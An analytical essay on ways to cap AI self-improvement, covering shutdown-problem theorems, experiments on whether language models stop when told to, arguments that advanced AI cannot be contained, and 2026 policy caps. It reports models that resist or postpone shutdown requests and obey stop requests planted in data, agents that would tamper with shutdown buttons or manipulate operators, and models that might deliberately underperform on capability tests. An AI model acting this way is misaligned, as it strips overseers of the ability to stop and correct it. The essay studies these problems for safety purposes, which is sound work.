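Scrivens's theorem is a bigger problem for someone who wants safe improvement to continue forever than for someone who wants to limit improvement, because a gate that stays within its budget accepts fewer and fewer updates unless its evidence improves. For a capability cap, an "unsafe" update would be one that takes the model above the ceiling. The budget would then limit the risk of ever letting a model past the ceiling, and the wrongly rejected updates would be ones that stayed below it. As with a sound gate, a cap can tolerate many such rejections.

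The theorem doesn't make anyone stay within the error budget. A company could keep accepting updates at a steady rate and let the total risk grow, and it would be under pressure to do so whenever the gate rejected a valuable update. It could also declare the budget used up and start a new one, but Wu and colleagues warn that this loses the original guarantee. They also require that the AI be unable to change the evaluator, the certificate code or the record of the remaining budget. If the budget were used as a cap, the company's own managers would have to be unable to change them too.

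A million updates is also far more than a company would submit if the gate judged only whole new models. If the company submitted 20 models and the total risk was set at 1 percent, then by the formula for the ceiling, a gate with a separation of 1 would accept about 0.2 of them on average even if all 20 were safe, which is practically a ban. With a separation of 3, it could accept about 8. Such a cap would therefore loosen considerably if the company's tests improved.

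The theorem also counts updates regardless of their size. If each of 87 accepted updates improved the AI by 5 percent, it would end up about 70 times better. If "unsafe" only means harmful, all 87 could be safe and the budget would not prevent this improvement, so capping self-improvement would still require a limit on capability.

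## Theorems about whether an AI will accept being stopped

If a company finds that a model has passed a ceiling, someone has to stop it, and the cap fails if the model can prevent this. Several results in decision theory concern when an AI would try to avoid being stopped.

### The shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. A corrigible AI lets its programmers change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, and tends to repair safety measures that break. It also preserves their ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems. This requirement matters most for recursive self-improvement, because a cap on one model achieves little if the model's successor exceeds it.

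The researchers study a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and should not try to prevent or cause a press. It should build only successors that also obey the button, and it should otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The obvious design rewards the agent for shutting down when its shutdown button is pressed. The agent then gains by preventing a press if the reward is lower than what it expects from carrying on, and by causing one if the reward is higher. Soares and colleagues examine utility indifference, a technique from their co-author Stuart Armstrong that keeps adjusting the reward so that the agent expects the same utility either way. In their version, the agent does shut down after a press, and won't give up any utility to make a press more or less likely.

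However, the agent also won't give up anything to make its successors obey the button. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and it would take an extra minute to make the machines respond to the button. The agent won't spend that minute, however dangerous the result, because the adjustment compensates it for whatever it loses in a shutdown.

The agent may also press its own button to avoid a low score. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. Its compensation for a shutdown is the score it expects when nobody presses the button. If it builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, and the compensation rises to 10. The agent then expects 10 points however the coin lands, so it builds the device.

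Soares and colleagues left the problem open.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved more general results, which don't require the agent to maximise expected utility. "Prefers" here only describes how an agent acts, and an "outcome" may be uncertain, like a lottery ticket. The theorems use these conditions:

| Condition | In plain words | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
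| Option Set Independence | Other available options don't affect which of two outcomes the agent prefers | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y for the agent, and Y as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its next choice and takes it into account now | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't care whether it tampered with the button, only about what else happens | 1 |
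| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good outcomes makes no difference to the agent | 1 |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y | 1 |
| Completeness | For any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or finds them exactly equal | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | Two runs are equally good if they achieve the same at every step and any shutdown comes at the same step | 3 |
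| Patience | The agent will accept less now for enough more later | 3 |

Theorem 1 covers an agent that can change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed, at no cost to itself. The agent will always try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome where it keeps running, and to cause one if it prefers the outcome where it shuts down.

Theorem 2 shows that an agent can rarely avoid having such a preference. If it has no preference between X and Y, then anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover from 0 to 5 of them in either a short run or a long one. Between two runs of the same length, it always prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button.

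Theorem 3 adds that a patient agent will sometimes give up part of its goal early on to prevent or cause a press of its shutdown button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. In Thornley's example, an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. It can discover 50 facts today and then be shut down, or spend today preventing the shutdown and discover 101 facts tomorrow. It therefore prevents the shutdown, giving up the 50 facts it could have discovered today.

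The example assumes that the attempt will work. An agent that maximises the expected number of facts would make this sacrifice only if the attempt lowered the chance of shutdown by more than 50/101, or about 50 percentage points. It therefore helps to make tampering less reliable and to increase the sacrifice it requires, but the agent would accept a larger sacrifice if it had more to gain tomorrow.

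### Dropping a condition

Thornley argues that we can be sure an agent will leave its shutdown button alone only if we are sure that it breaks at least one condition. Utility indifference breaks Option Set Independence, but it has the problems that Soares and colleagues found. Training an agent to dislike tampering would break another condition, but Thornley objects that nobody can yet tell whether the trained dislike is general or strong enough. An impatient agent would give up less to tamper with the button, but it would also be less useful.

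Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that nobody in Thornley's setting has asked the agent to shut down. A request is evidence that continuing may be harmful, so an agent that cares about people might prefer to stop when asked. But Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that programmers' errors in the agent's reward function can remove this incentive. Thorstad's reply works for an agent whose values are roughly right, but people most need to be able to shut an agent down when its values are wrong.

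Thornley's own proposal drops Completeness. A person may have no preference between working as a lawyer and working as a musician, and still have none if the law firm offers another $100. If she had found the jobs exactly equal, the extra $100 would have made her prefer the law job. An agent that similarly lacks preferences between runs of different lengths could want to achieve as much as possible in a run of any given length without preferring a longer run.

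Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained small agents to behave this way. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins on a grid for two steps, or for five if it first presses a button that delays shutdown. A standard agent learns to press the button and collect more coins. The trained agents choose between the short and long runs at random, then collect as many coins as they can in the time. Thorstad objects that an agent that often ignores the longer run may miss any number of coins. Losing some performance may be acceptable for a cap. A bigger concern is that the method is meant to remove the agent's reason to give something up for a delay, but an agent that chooses evenly still delays its shutdown half the time when it has to give up nothing.

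In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. It would have no reason to resist shutdown, but it might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem can be overcome.

### Nayebi's five ordered values

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate scores, in order of importance:

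1. waiting for a person's approval before acting
2. keeping the off-switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on safety. For example, if approval has weight 10 and the task has weight 1, with scores between −1 and 1, acting without approval loses 20 points, and the most the agent can gain from the task is 2. This weighting breaks Thornley's condition that the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself.

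Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, an agent that maximises this total always waits, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. The person must still use the switch well. Nayebi also shows that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, since it may carry out a harmful action that somebody approved.

Another theorem covers many rounds and agents that create other agents. It bounds the chance of a violation even if the agent has learned its scores imperfectly, but only under very restrictive conditions. Let γ be the value the agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. Every safety margin must be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. One of these margins is at most the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of that sum, so γ must be below 1/9. By Thornley's argument, an agent that impatient would be of little use. Even at γ = 1/10, the bound on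 the chance of a violation grows about tenfold with each extra round.

The theorem also assumes that every new agent inherits the five values exactly. A program that copies itself could ensure this, but a company that trains a new model can't simply copy the old model's values into it.

Nayebi considers an agent that someone has altered so that it no longer has these values. No program can determine, for every altered agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof is similar to the one with HaltHarm.

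The question becomes decidable if the checker looks only at a fixed number of steps, much as a time limit made the question decidable for Moser and colleagues. Nayebi claims that a randomised check can then efficiently decide whether the agent has zero chance of a violation within those steps, without revealing the model's weights to the checker. However, a sample of runs can't distinguish a zero chance from a very small one. An agent that misbehaves in one run in a million would pass 1,000 test runs 99.9 percent of the time. The result also doesn't cover anything the agent does after the last step.

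### Whether current models stop when told to

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) replayed recordings of coding work to seven language models, inserted a request to stop, and observed how each model responded. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks on a computer's command line) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). They tested six versions of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Postponing, refusing and continuing to work all counted as non-compliance.

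Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent on all three.

In a smaller test without the signature system, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench 2 was 47.5 percent and Fable 5's was 23.0 percent, up from zero. Some models that usually obeyed real requests also obeyed fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 requests the researchers planted in files and other data, while Qwen stopped for none. *The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off with a different test, in which only two of twelve models could be stopped without also being exploitable.

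Researchers disagree about whether results like these show resistance or confusion. The dispute began with an earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which the three most capable of thirteen models resisted shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time while solving maths problems. Thorstad points out that an instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, though only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models with clearer instructions.

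The results from Biyani and colleagues give some support to both sides. Non-compliance rates were mostly much lower when models could check who had sent the request. Of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses whose reasons the researchers labelled, 18.5 percent agreed to stop but chose "postpone", which looks like confusion about the options. But 60.8 percent of all non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine. Some models said they wanted to finish their work first, which is still a failure to stop, whether or not the model cares about staying on.

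The test can't show whether Thornley's theorems describe these models, because the models had no way to influence whether a request arrived. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals given in the prompt, and a model might resist more when pursuing a goal it acquired in training.

Even a low rate of noncompliance matters when a company runs many agents. If it told 100 agents to stop and each independently had a 0.3 percent chance of not complying, the chance that all 100 stopped would be about 74 percent. If each had a 3.6 percent chance of not complying, the chance that all stopped would be about 3 percent. The company would need a way to stop the remaining agents that didn't depend on their cooperation.

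### Which caps need the AI's cooperation

Thornley's theorems apply only to agents with certain preferences and some power over the shutdown button. He contrasts these agents with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know that people can turn it off and couldn't prevent them from doing so, so its preferences don't affect whether it stops.

Some caps do depend on what the AI prefers. An instruction to stop improving at a certain level works only if the AI follows it. A rule that each model must build only successors that obey the same cap works only if the AI is motivated to pass the cap on, and utility indifference failed to provide that kind of motivation. A capability test also depends on the model's cooperation, because the model might deliberately do badly.

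Other caps can work on an unwilling AI. A company can cut off the AI's computing power or withhold access to the systems that train new models. A 14-day wait depends on the model's cooperation if the company only tells it not to work on its successor during that time, but not if the company blocks its access to the training systems until day 15.

Some caps also give an AI more reason to resist than others. By Thornley's definition, a perfectly patient agent cares how many facts it discovers, but not when. A delay that only postpones its work gives it no reason to resist, but a permanent ceiling that reduces the total number of facts it discovers does.

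Outside enforcement works only while the AI can't interfere with it, and a more capable AI may be able to. Enforcement also depends on the people in charge, who may rely on the AI's own reports when deciding whether to lift a cap. They can cut off its computing power even if the AI is dishonest, but they may need it to be honest to decide when to restore access.

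## Arguments from control theory that no AI can be contained for long

A company that enforces a cap from outside has to keep up with whatever the AI does. Some researchers argue that nobody can do this forever, because an AI that acts on the whole world has more effects than any controller can track. They draw partly on cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

### Sixteen disturbances and four responses

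W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, set out the law of requisite variety in 1956 in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He used "variety" to mean the number of different possibilities. The law limits how far a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes.

Suppose a room starts at 20 degrees and the weather warms it by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 15. That makes 16 possible disturbances. A cooler has four settings, which lower the temperature by 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees. If the cooler always picks the setting that keeps the temperatures as few as possible, the results look like this:

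| Warming | Cooling | Final temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 20 |
| 4, 5, 6 or 7 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 24 |
| 8, 9, 10 or 11 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 28 |
| 12, 13, 14 or 15 | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 32 |

No rule for choosing among the cooler's four settings can reduce the number of possible final temperatures below four. At any one setting, different amounts of warming lead to different temperatures, so each setting can bring only one amount of warming to, say, 24 degrees. Four settings can therefore bring at most four amounts to the same temperature, and 16 amounts must lead to at least 16/4 = 4 temperatures. To hold the room at a single temperature, the cooler would need 16 settings.

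This calculation assumes that the same response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome, but in real surroundings this often happens. If each setting turned every group of four amounts of warming into one temperature, perhaps because the walls were thick, the minimum would fall to 16/(4 × 4) = 1. *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this effect buffering. Ashby's example is a tortoise's shell, which makes many kinds of blow harmless without a separate response to each. He contrasts it with a fencer who wears no armour and has to parry every thrust.

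The law also concerns how many outcomes are possible, not whether they are harmful. Suppose the room only has to stay at or below 32 degrees. The cooler can then stay on its highest setting whatever the weather. The room may end up at any of 16 temperatures, from 17 to 32, but it never gets too hot. A cap is a requirement of this kind, because it sets an upper limit rather than a constant level.

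A long run does not by itself make a regulator fail, either. Ashby describes a water bath that is disturbed perhaps 400 times a year, each time by a draught, sunshine or a cold object. The number of possible sequences, 3⁴⁰⁰, has 191 digits, but a regulator can handle them all if it has the right response to each of the three kinds of disturbance. It is at risk only when a fourth kind occurs. A self-improving AI might well produce new kinds, which is a more serious worry than the length of the run.

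### What the good regulator theorem proves

The good regulator theorem, from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), is much weaker than the claim that a controller must be as complex as what it controls. People sometimes make that claim, usually with this theorem in mind.

In the theorem, an event in the system and the regulator's response to it together determine the outcome. The regulator is optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, as measured by their entropy. A regulator that always produced the same disastrous outcome would count as perfect, because its outcomes would have zero entropy. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same event in the same way. Its responses are therefore a function of the system's events, and they call this function a model.

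To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responded to the same event in two ways that led to different outcomes. If it chose the response leading to the more common outcome more often, the outcomes would be more predictable, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All its responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it loses nothing by always using just one of them.

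The cooler in the table is such a regulator if every amount of warming is equally likely. Its response is the remainder when the warming is divided by 4, so it responds the same way to 1, 5, 9 and 13 degrees. This "model" has four states for a system that has sixteen. A function can also be constant, as when the cooler stays on one setting.

Conant and Ashby concede that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is more complicated than necessary. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth wrote that the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper might be the most misleading he had seen on a mathematical paper. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) agree that Conant and Ashby's paper doesn't prove the claim in its title. They prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment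 and updating them, but those beliefs may be trivial.

Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle. Ruffini (2025) explains in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances in a linear system must contain a copy of whatever generates them, which may be far simpler than the whole system. Ruffini's own theorem does not require a copy. He measures regulation by how much the regulator reduces the length of the shortest description of the outcome, and argues that a regulator that reduces it by many bits very probably shares about that many bits of information with the world. By this measure, the information a regulator needs depends on how much order it imposes, so a regulator that imposes little order may need little information.

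### The argument of Landry and Ellen

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, developed an argument that no controller can keep advanced AI safe in the long run, and Remmelt Ellen has explained it to AI safety researchers. It concerns what *Limits to Control*, a wiki page that Ellen edited in July 2025, calls fully autonomous AI: an assembly of artificial parts that keeps learning and maintains itself without needing people or any other organic life. Safety here means only that conditions on Earth stay within the range in which humans can survive. The argument goes roughly like this:

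1. Parts wear out, so self-sufficient machinery must run the mines, factories and power plants that replace them.
2. To control the machinery, something has to detect its effects, model them, simulate what they will lead to, compare that with what people need, and correct the difference. Each stage misses something, even if the AI itself is the controller, because the world it affects is far larger than its model of the world.
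3. Some of the missed effects happen to help the parts that caused them to last longer or to be copied more often.
4. Those parts become more common. This is selection, as in evolution, and it requires no plan.
5. Machines thrive in conditions that people can't tolerate. Making chips, for example, involves temperatures above 1,400 °C. Selection therefore gradually changes the environment to suit machines.
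6. Eventually, humans can no longer survive in it.

Ellen calls this process substrate-needs convergence. It differs from the more familiar worry that an AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Nobody has to want the result, so giving the AI good values may not prevent it. He compares it to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. A rat is far more capable than the parasite, but can't detect or correct what the parasite does to it. Ellen adds that safety checks remove the harmful variants they can detect, and that the ones they can't detect can then take their place.

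One critic replied that an AI with good values would foresee this danger and avoid it, if necessary by shutting itself down. Ellen answered that this assumes the AI can track and correct its effects well enough, contrary to step 2. But step 2 shows only that the AI will fail to track and correct some of its effects. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking individual air molecules. To answer the critic, Ellen needs the stronger claim that some lethal effects will escape an AI that is actively looking for them, and will keep escaping it until it is too late. He accepts that machines could measure and control temperature and pressure locally, but expects selection to act on countless other conditions too. He doesn't show that any of these would both kill people and go unnoticed.

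Ellen himself writes that all control is incomplete, and that what matters is whether we can achieve as much control as we need. That seems right to me, and it makes this a question of quantity, which we won't answer by listing things a controller can't do.

Another critic thought Ellen's argument showed at most that building such an AI would be unwise, and that she was wrong to present it as a logical impossibility. The critic pointed out that children learn to follow rules that restrict them. Ellen replied that children depend on adults and evolved to learn from them, while self-sufficient machines would have no such reason to follow our instructions. The critic answered that designers could try to build in what evolution gave children, and might make it reliable enough to last for geological ages. Neither could estimate how reliable it would be.

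### The programme so far

Landry, Ellen and others have tried to turn the argument into mathematics. According to a call for mathematicians to join the project, nobody had yet used mathematical notation to prove uncontainability from empirically sound premises. Landry had already formalised his reasoning, according to the call, but in a mixture of computer programs and his own analytical language that other researchers couldn't easily follow.

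Anders Sandberg, a researcher known for his work at Oxford on the long-term future, spent about eight hours in conversation working out what the argument was. He proposed studying it with simple functions that map bit strings to bit strings, some representing the AI and others the system meant to align it. The functions would vary in complexity and in "hashiness", or how thoroughly they mix their input.

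If a function just copies its input, a controller can get any output by supplying it as the input. If the function scrambles its input thoroughly, the controller may have no better method than trial and error. Getting a particular 10-bit output would then take about a thousand attempts on average, and a 20-bit output about a million. If advanced AI resembled the second kind of function, controlling it in detail would soon become impractical. However, companies train AI systems to respond to instructions in useful ways, and few customers would use a system that scrambled every instruction. Applying the model to AI would require a reason why an AI's long-term effects depend on its instructions in this scrambled way even when its everyday behaviour doesn't.

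Researchers in the programme arranged to meet at the University of Louisville from 11 to 13 June 2025. HorizonOmega's announcement, *Limits to Control Workshop*, presents the idea that people may not keep enough control over AI as a hypothesis. The planned sessions included one by Thibaud Veron on toy models of control and a talk by Sandberg on theoretical limits to control, subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that advanced AI is uncontrollable, was also due to attend. The announcement lists a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Veron, but no published version seems to be available.

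In a later paper from outside the programme, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) proves that no fixed, sound verifier can certify every AI system that complies with a policy if such systems can be arbitrarily complex. He measures the complexity of a system's behaviour by the length of the shortest program that produces it. His result is another case of a sound gate that rejects some acceptable systems. It doesn't show that complex systems drift towards harm, which Landry and Ellen's argument requires. High complexity also doesn't always prevent certification. For example, a simple gate can tell that a program with no print instruction will never print "danger", however much random data the program contains.

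Virgo and colleagues count an agent as a good regulator if the agent and its environment have a set of acceptable states that they never leave once they are in it. This definition suggests that Landry and Ellen would have to show that self-sufficient machinery has no such set of states in which people survive. Someone could try to prove or refute that claim for a fully described model.

### The request for a toy model

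A reader of Ellen's work once asked for a short, concrete and fully specified argument, ideally formalised, with a simple setup that shows why superhuman AI would be uncontrollable. Ellen replied that a toy model would not be fully specified, and that a fully specified argument would be so long that people would give up on it. He compared such an argument to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which required a new formal language and were difficult even for mathematicians.

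The reader later withdrew most of the request, agreeing that a complete formal argument would be very hard to write and would probably persuade few people who weren't already persuaded. But the reader still thought even an incomplete toy model would help a lot in communicating the idea.

I think the reader conceded too much. A model can be both simple and fully specified, like the cooler with its 16 amounts of warming. A simple model can't describe the whole world, so Ellen is right that a toy wouldn't settle whether real AI is controllable, but it would show which assumption the conclusion depends on. The two-line program HaltHarm did this for the containment proof, because everyone could follow it and see that the doubtful step was the one from the program to an actual superintelligence. However hard Gödel's proof was to read, other mathematicians could check it.

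Incomplete control can be enough, as a very crude model illustrates. Suppose a harmful variant of some machine part grows by 5 percent a year relative to its rivals, and inspectors find and remove a fixed share of the copies each year. If they remove 10 percent, the variant's numbers change by a factor of 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 a year and it dies out, even though the inspectors miss nine copies in ten. If they remove only 2 percent, the factor is 1.029 and the variant spreads. The threshold in this example is a little under 5 percent.

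Landry and Ellen would say that selection favours variants that the inspectors rarely find. That may be true, but then their argument depends on such variants existing, being lethal, and staying hidden as they spread, and a better model would have to support those claims.

### Caps and the variety of what they control

Ashby lists several remedies for a regulator that faces more variety than it can handle. People can accept a wider range of outcomes or make the regulator more powerful. They may also find that the disturbances vary less than they seemed to, because some combinations never occur. A cap can deliberately reduce that variety by limiting what the controlled system can do.

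Suppose an AI may or may not do each of four things: use the internet, start copies of itself, change its own code and order hardware. That gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and under the law's assumptions an overseer with four responses can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 16/4 = 4. If the company removes the AI's ability to change its code and order hardware, only four combinations remain. The minimum is then 4/4 = 1, so the same overseer's four responses may be enough.

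A limit on computing power works partly in this way, because an AI can't do some things without enough computing power. A waiting period doesn't reduce what the AI can eventually do, but by slowing the AI down it helps with another problem Ashby describes, which is that a response may come too late to affect the outcome. Ashby's own remedy is to get information to the regulator faster.

The law still applies to whoever enforces the cap, because every way around the cap is a disturbance they must handle. They are better off if one barrier stops many kinds of attempt, as the tortoise's shell does, than if they must respond to each attempt separately.

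Landry and Ellen's argument covers a much longer period than most caps do. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, an earlier version of the wiki page, Ellen defined "long term" in practice as over a thousand years, and the 2025 version changed this to hundreds of years. Landry estimates that selection among self-sufficient machines would cause extinction across the ecosystem in under 500 years.

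The crude model gives a similar timescale if nobody removes any copies. A variant that starts as one part in a billion and gains 5 percent a year on its rivals takes about 425 years to make up half of all parts. After five years it is about 1.3 parts in a billion, so a five-year cap would expire long before the variant mattered. The rate is a guess, though, and software can spread much faster than factories. At 5 percent a week, the variant would reach half in about eight years.

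Even at a faster rate, the argument wouldn't apply to today's models, because they aren't self-sufficient. People still make their chips, run their power stations and repair their data centres, and can stop doing so. If the argument is right, it is a reason to have a cap. According to the call for mathematicians, a proof of uncontainability would shift effort from making such AI safe towards restricting its development. A cap that kept AI from running its own mines, factories and power plants would prevent step 1, but it would have to last for as long as anyone could build such machinery, which could be centuries.

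## Caps on time, use and computing power

The caps that AI companies and campaigners proposed in 2026 would last weeks or months. Most of them limit how soon the newest model may help build the next one, who may use it for that work, or how much computing power the work gets.

### Anthropic's 14 days

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow how fast they make their models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law to do this. It lists five principles, one of which is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

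One proposed cap is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help improve later ones. It would apply only to models of "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the proposal in full and calls it promising.

Anthropic has set itself a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment rather than a permanent commitment (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

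Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor at once and gives people more time to study the model before it contributes to the next one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic did postpone its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training, on huge amounts of text) by at least six weeks, from November to January.

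### Twenty-six generations a year

Here, a model counts as a new generation if the previous model helped build it. Under Anthropic's rule, a model can't help build its successor until 14 days after it finishes training. Each generation therefore takes at least 14 days, even if the development work takes no time, so there can be at most 26 generations in a year. With a wait of 60 days the maximum is 6, and with 90 days it is 4.

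Development takes time, though, and the older model can keep working during the wait. Suppose each generation needs 60 days of work by the newest model. If no work gets done during a 14-day wait, a generation takes 74 days. If the older model works on the successor at half the newest model's speed, it does 7 days' worth of that work during the wait. The newest model then needs 53 more days, so the generation takes 67 days.

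| Wait | Generations a year if the work takes no time | With 60 days of work, all after the wait | With 60 days of work, and the older model working during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 14 days | 26.1 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

A fixed wait slows self-improvement most when self-improvement is fastest. In this example the 14-day wait lowers the rate by only 10 to 19 percent. But if the newest model needed just one day to produce the next, the same wait would lower the rate from 365 generations a year to 24.

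The rule limits the number of generations but not the gain in each. If 26 generations each improve the AI by 10 percent, it ends the year about 12 times better. If 4 generations each double its ability, it ends the year 16 times better, even with a much longer wait between generations. A company that has to wait after each new model also has a reason to save up improvements for one large step. And the older model may produce several improved models during a single wait, with improvements that add up even though none of the new models can help with research yet.

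Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has estimated how much a wait would delay AI progress. He assumes that a 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. In the group's model, this wait delays AI that fully automates AI research by a median of about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait delays them by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively. The spread around these medians is wide.

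Lifland expects much less from the pretraining delay. The model estimates that the full six weeks would set progress back by only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Unlike a wait, which applies to every new AI model, the delay happens only once.

### Restrictions on who may use a model

Anthropic had tried a different kind of cap in June 2026, when it released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the models' system card (a company's report on a model's tests and safeguards), quoted in Willison (2026), the company had made Claude less effective at helping with frontier language models because recent models could speed up their own development. Examples of the restricted work were pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training on many machines, and AI chip design.

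Users wouldn't have known when this happened. Anthropic's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology were visible, but in these cases Claude would have given worse help without saying so. Anthropic planned to do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or lightly retraining it. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Willison disliked having a model silently corrupt its answers, and he reports that Anthropic backed down after widespread outrage from researchers.

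The restriction applied to outsiders and left Anthropic free to use its own models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison also quotes, proposed instead that the company with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. He claimed that the frontier then wouldn't advance, "by definition".

Howard's rule would let different companies take the lead without limiting the pace of self-improvement. The second-placed company could use the top model to build a better one and take the lead. It would then have to stop using its own model for research, but the others could use that model to overtake it. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement himself. He wanted to show what a company that does should accept.

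Amodei's proposed law raises the same issue. As he words it, nobody, including customers, could use the new model to improve future frontier models during the wait. A company would have to withhold the model from customers for 60 to 90 days or screen their requests, as Anthropic tried to do in June. A rule that covered only internal use would avoid this, but a rival could then rent the new model and use it to improve its own models on the day of its release.

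### What a fixed amount of computing allows

A cap on the computing power used to train a model would still allow better models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. Anthropic calls such a discovery a compute multiplier, a term it explained in a video for investors that Willison transcribed. With a multiplier of 4, a company can use 25 units of computing power to train a model that used to take 100, or use 100 units to train one that used to take 400.

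Suppose a regulator fixes the ceiling today, and algorithms become 3 or 6 times more efficient each year. A training run at the ceiling is then worth this many of today's:

| Years since the ceiling began | Algorithms 3 times better a year | Algorithms 6 times better a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 27 | 216 |

If the computing power needed to build a given model falls by two thirds a year, then after three years a company could build today's largest permitted model with less than 4 percent of what the cap allows. If it falls by five sixths a year, the company would need less than half a percent. To keep the cap's effect constant, the regulator would have to lower it at the same rate each year, so it would need to know that rate.

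Nobody knows the rate precisely. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the computing needed would fall by a factor of about 23 over three years, with a range of 6 to 147. A yearly factor of 6 would give 216 over three years, which is above that range, but the data end before AI did much of the research. Anthropic expects Claude to discover efficiency gains by itself, at an increasing pace. If the yearly factor started at 3 and doubled each year, the three-year total would be 3 × 6 × 12, which is also 216.

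Capability grows more slowly than these numbers suggest. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in ability multiplies the computing power needed. If each step took 10 times as much as the last, a factor of 27 would be worth about 1.4 steps, and a factor of 216 about 2.3.

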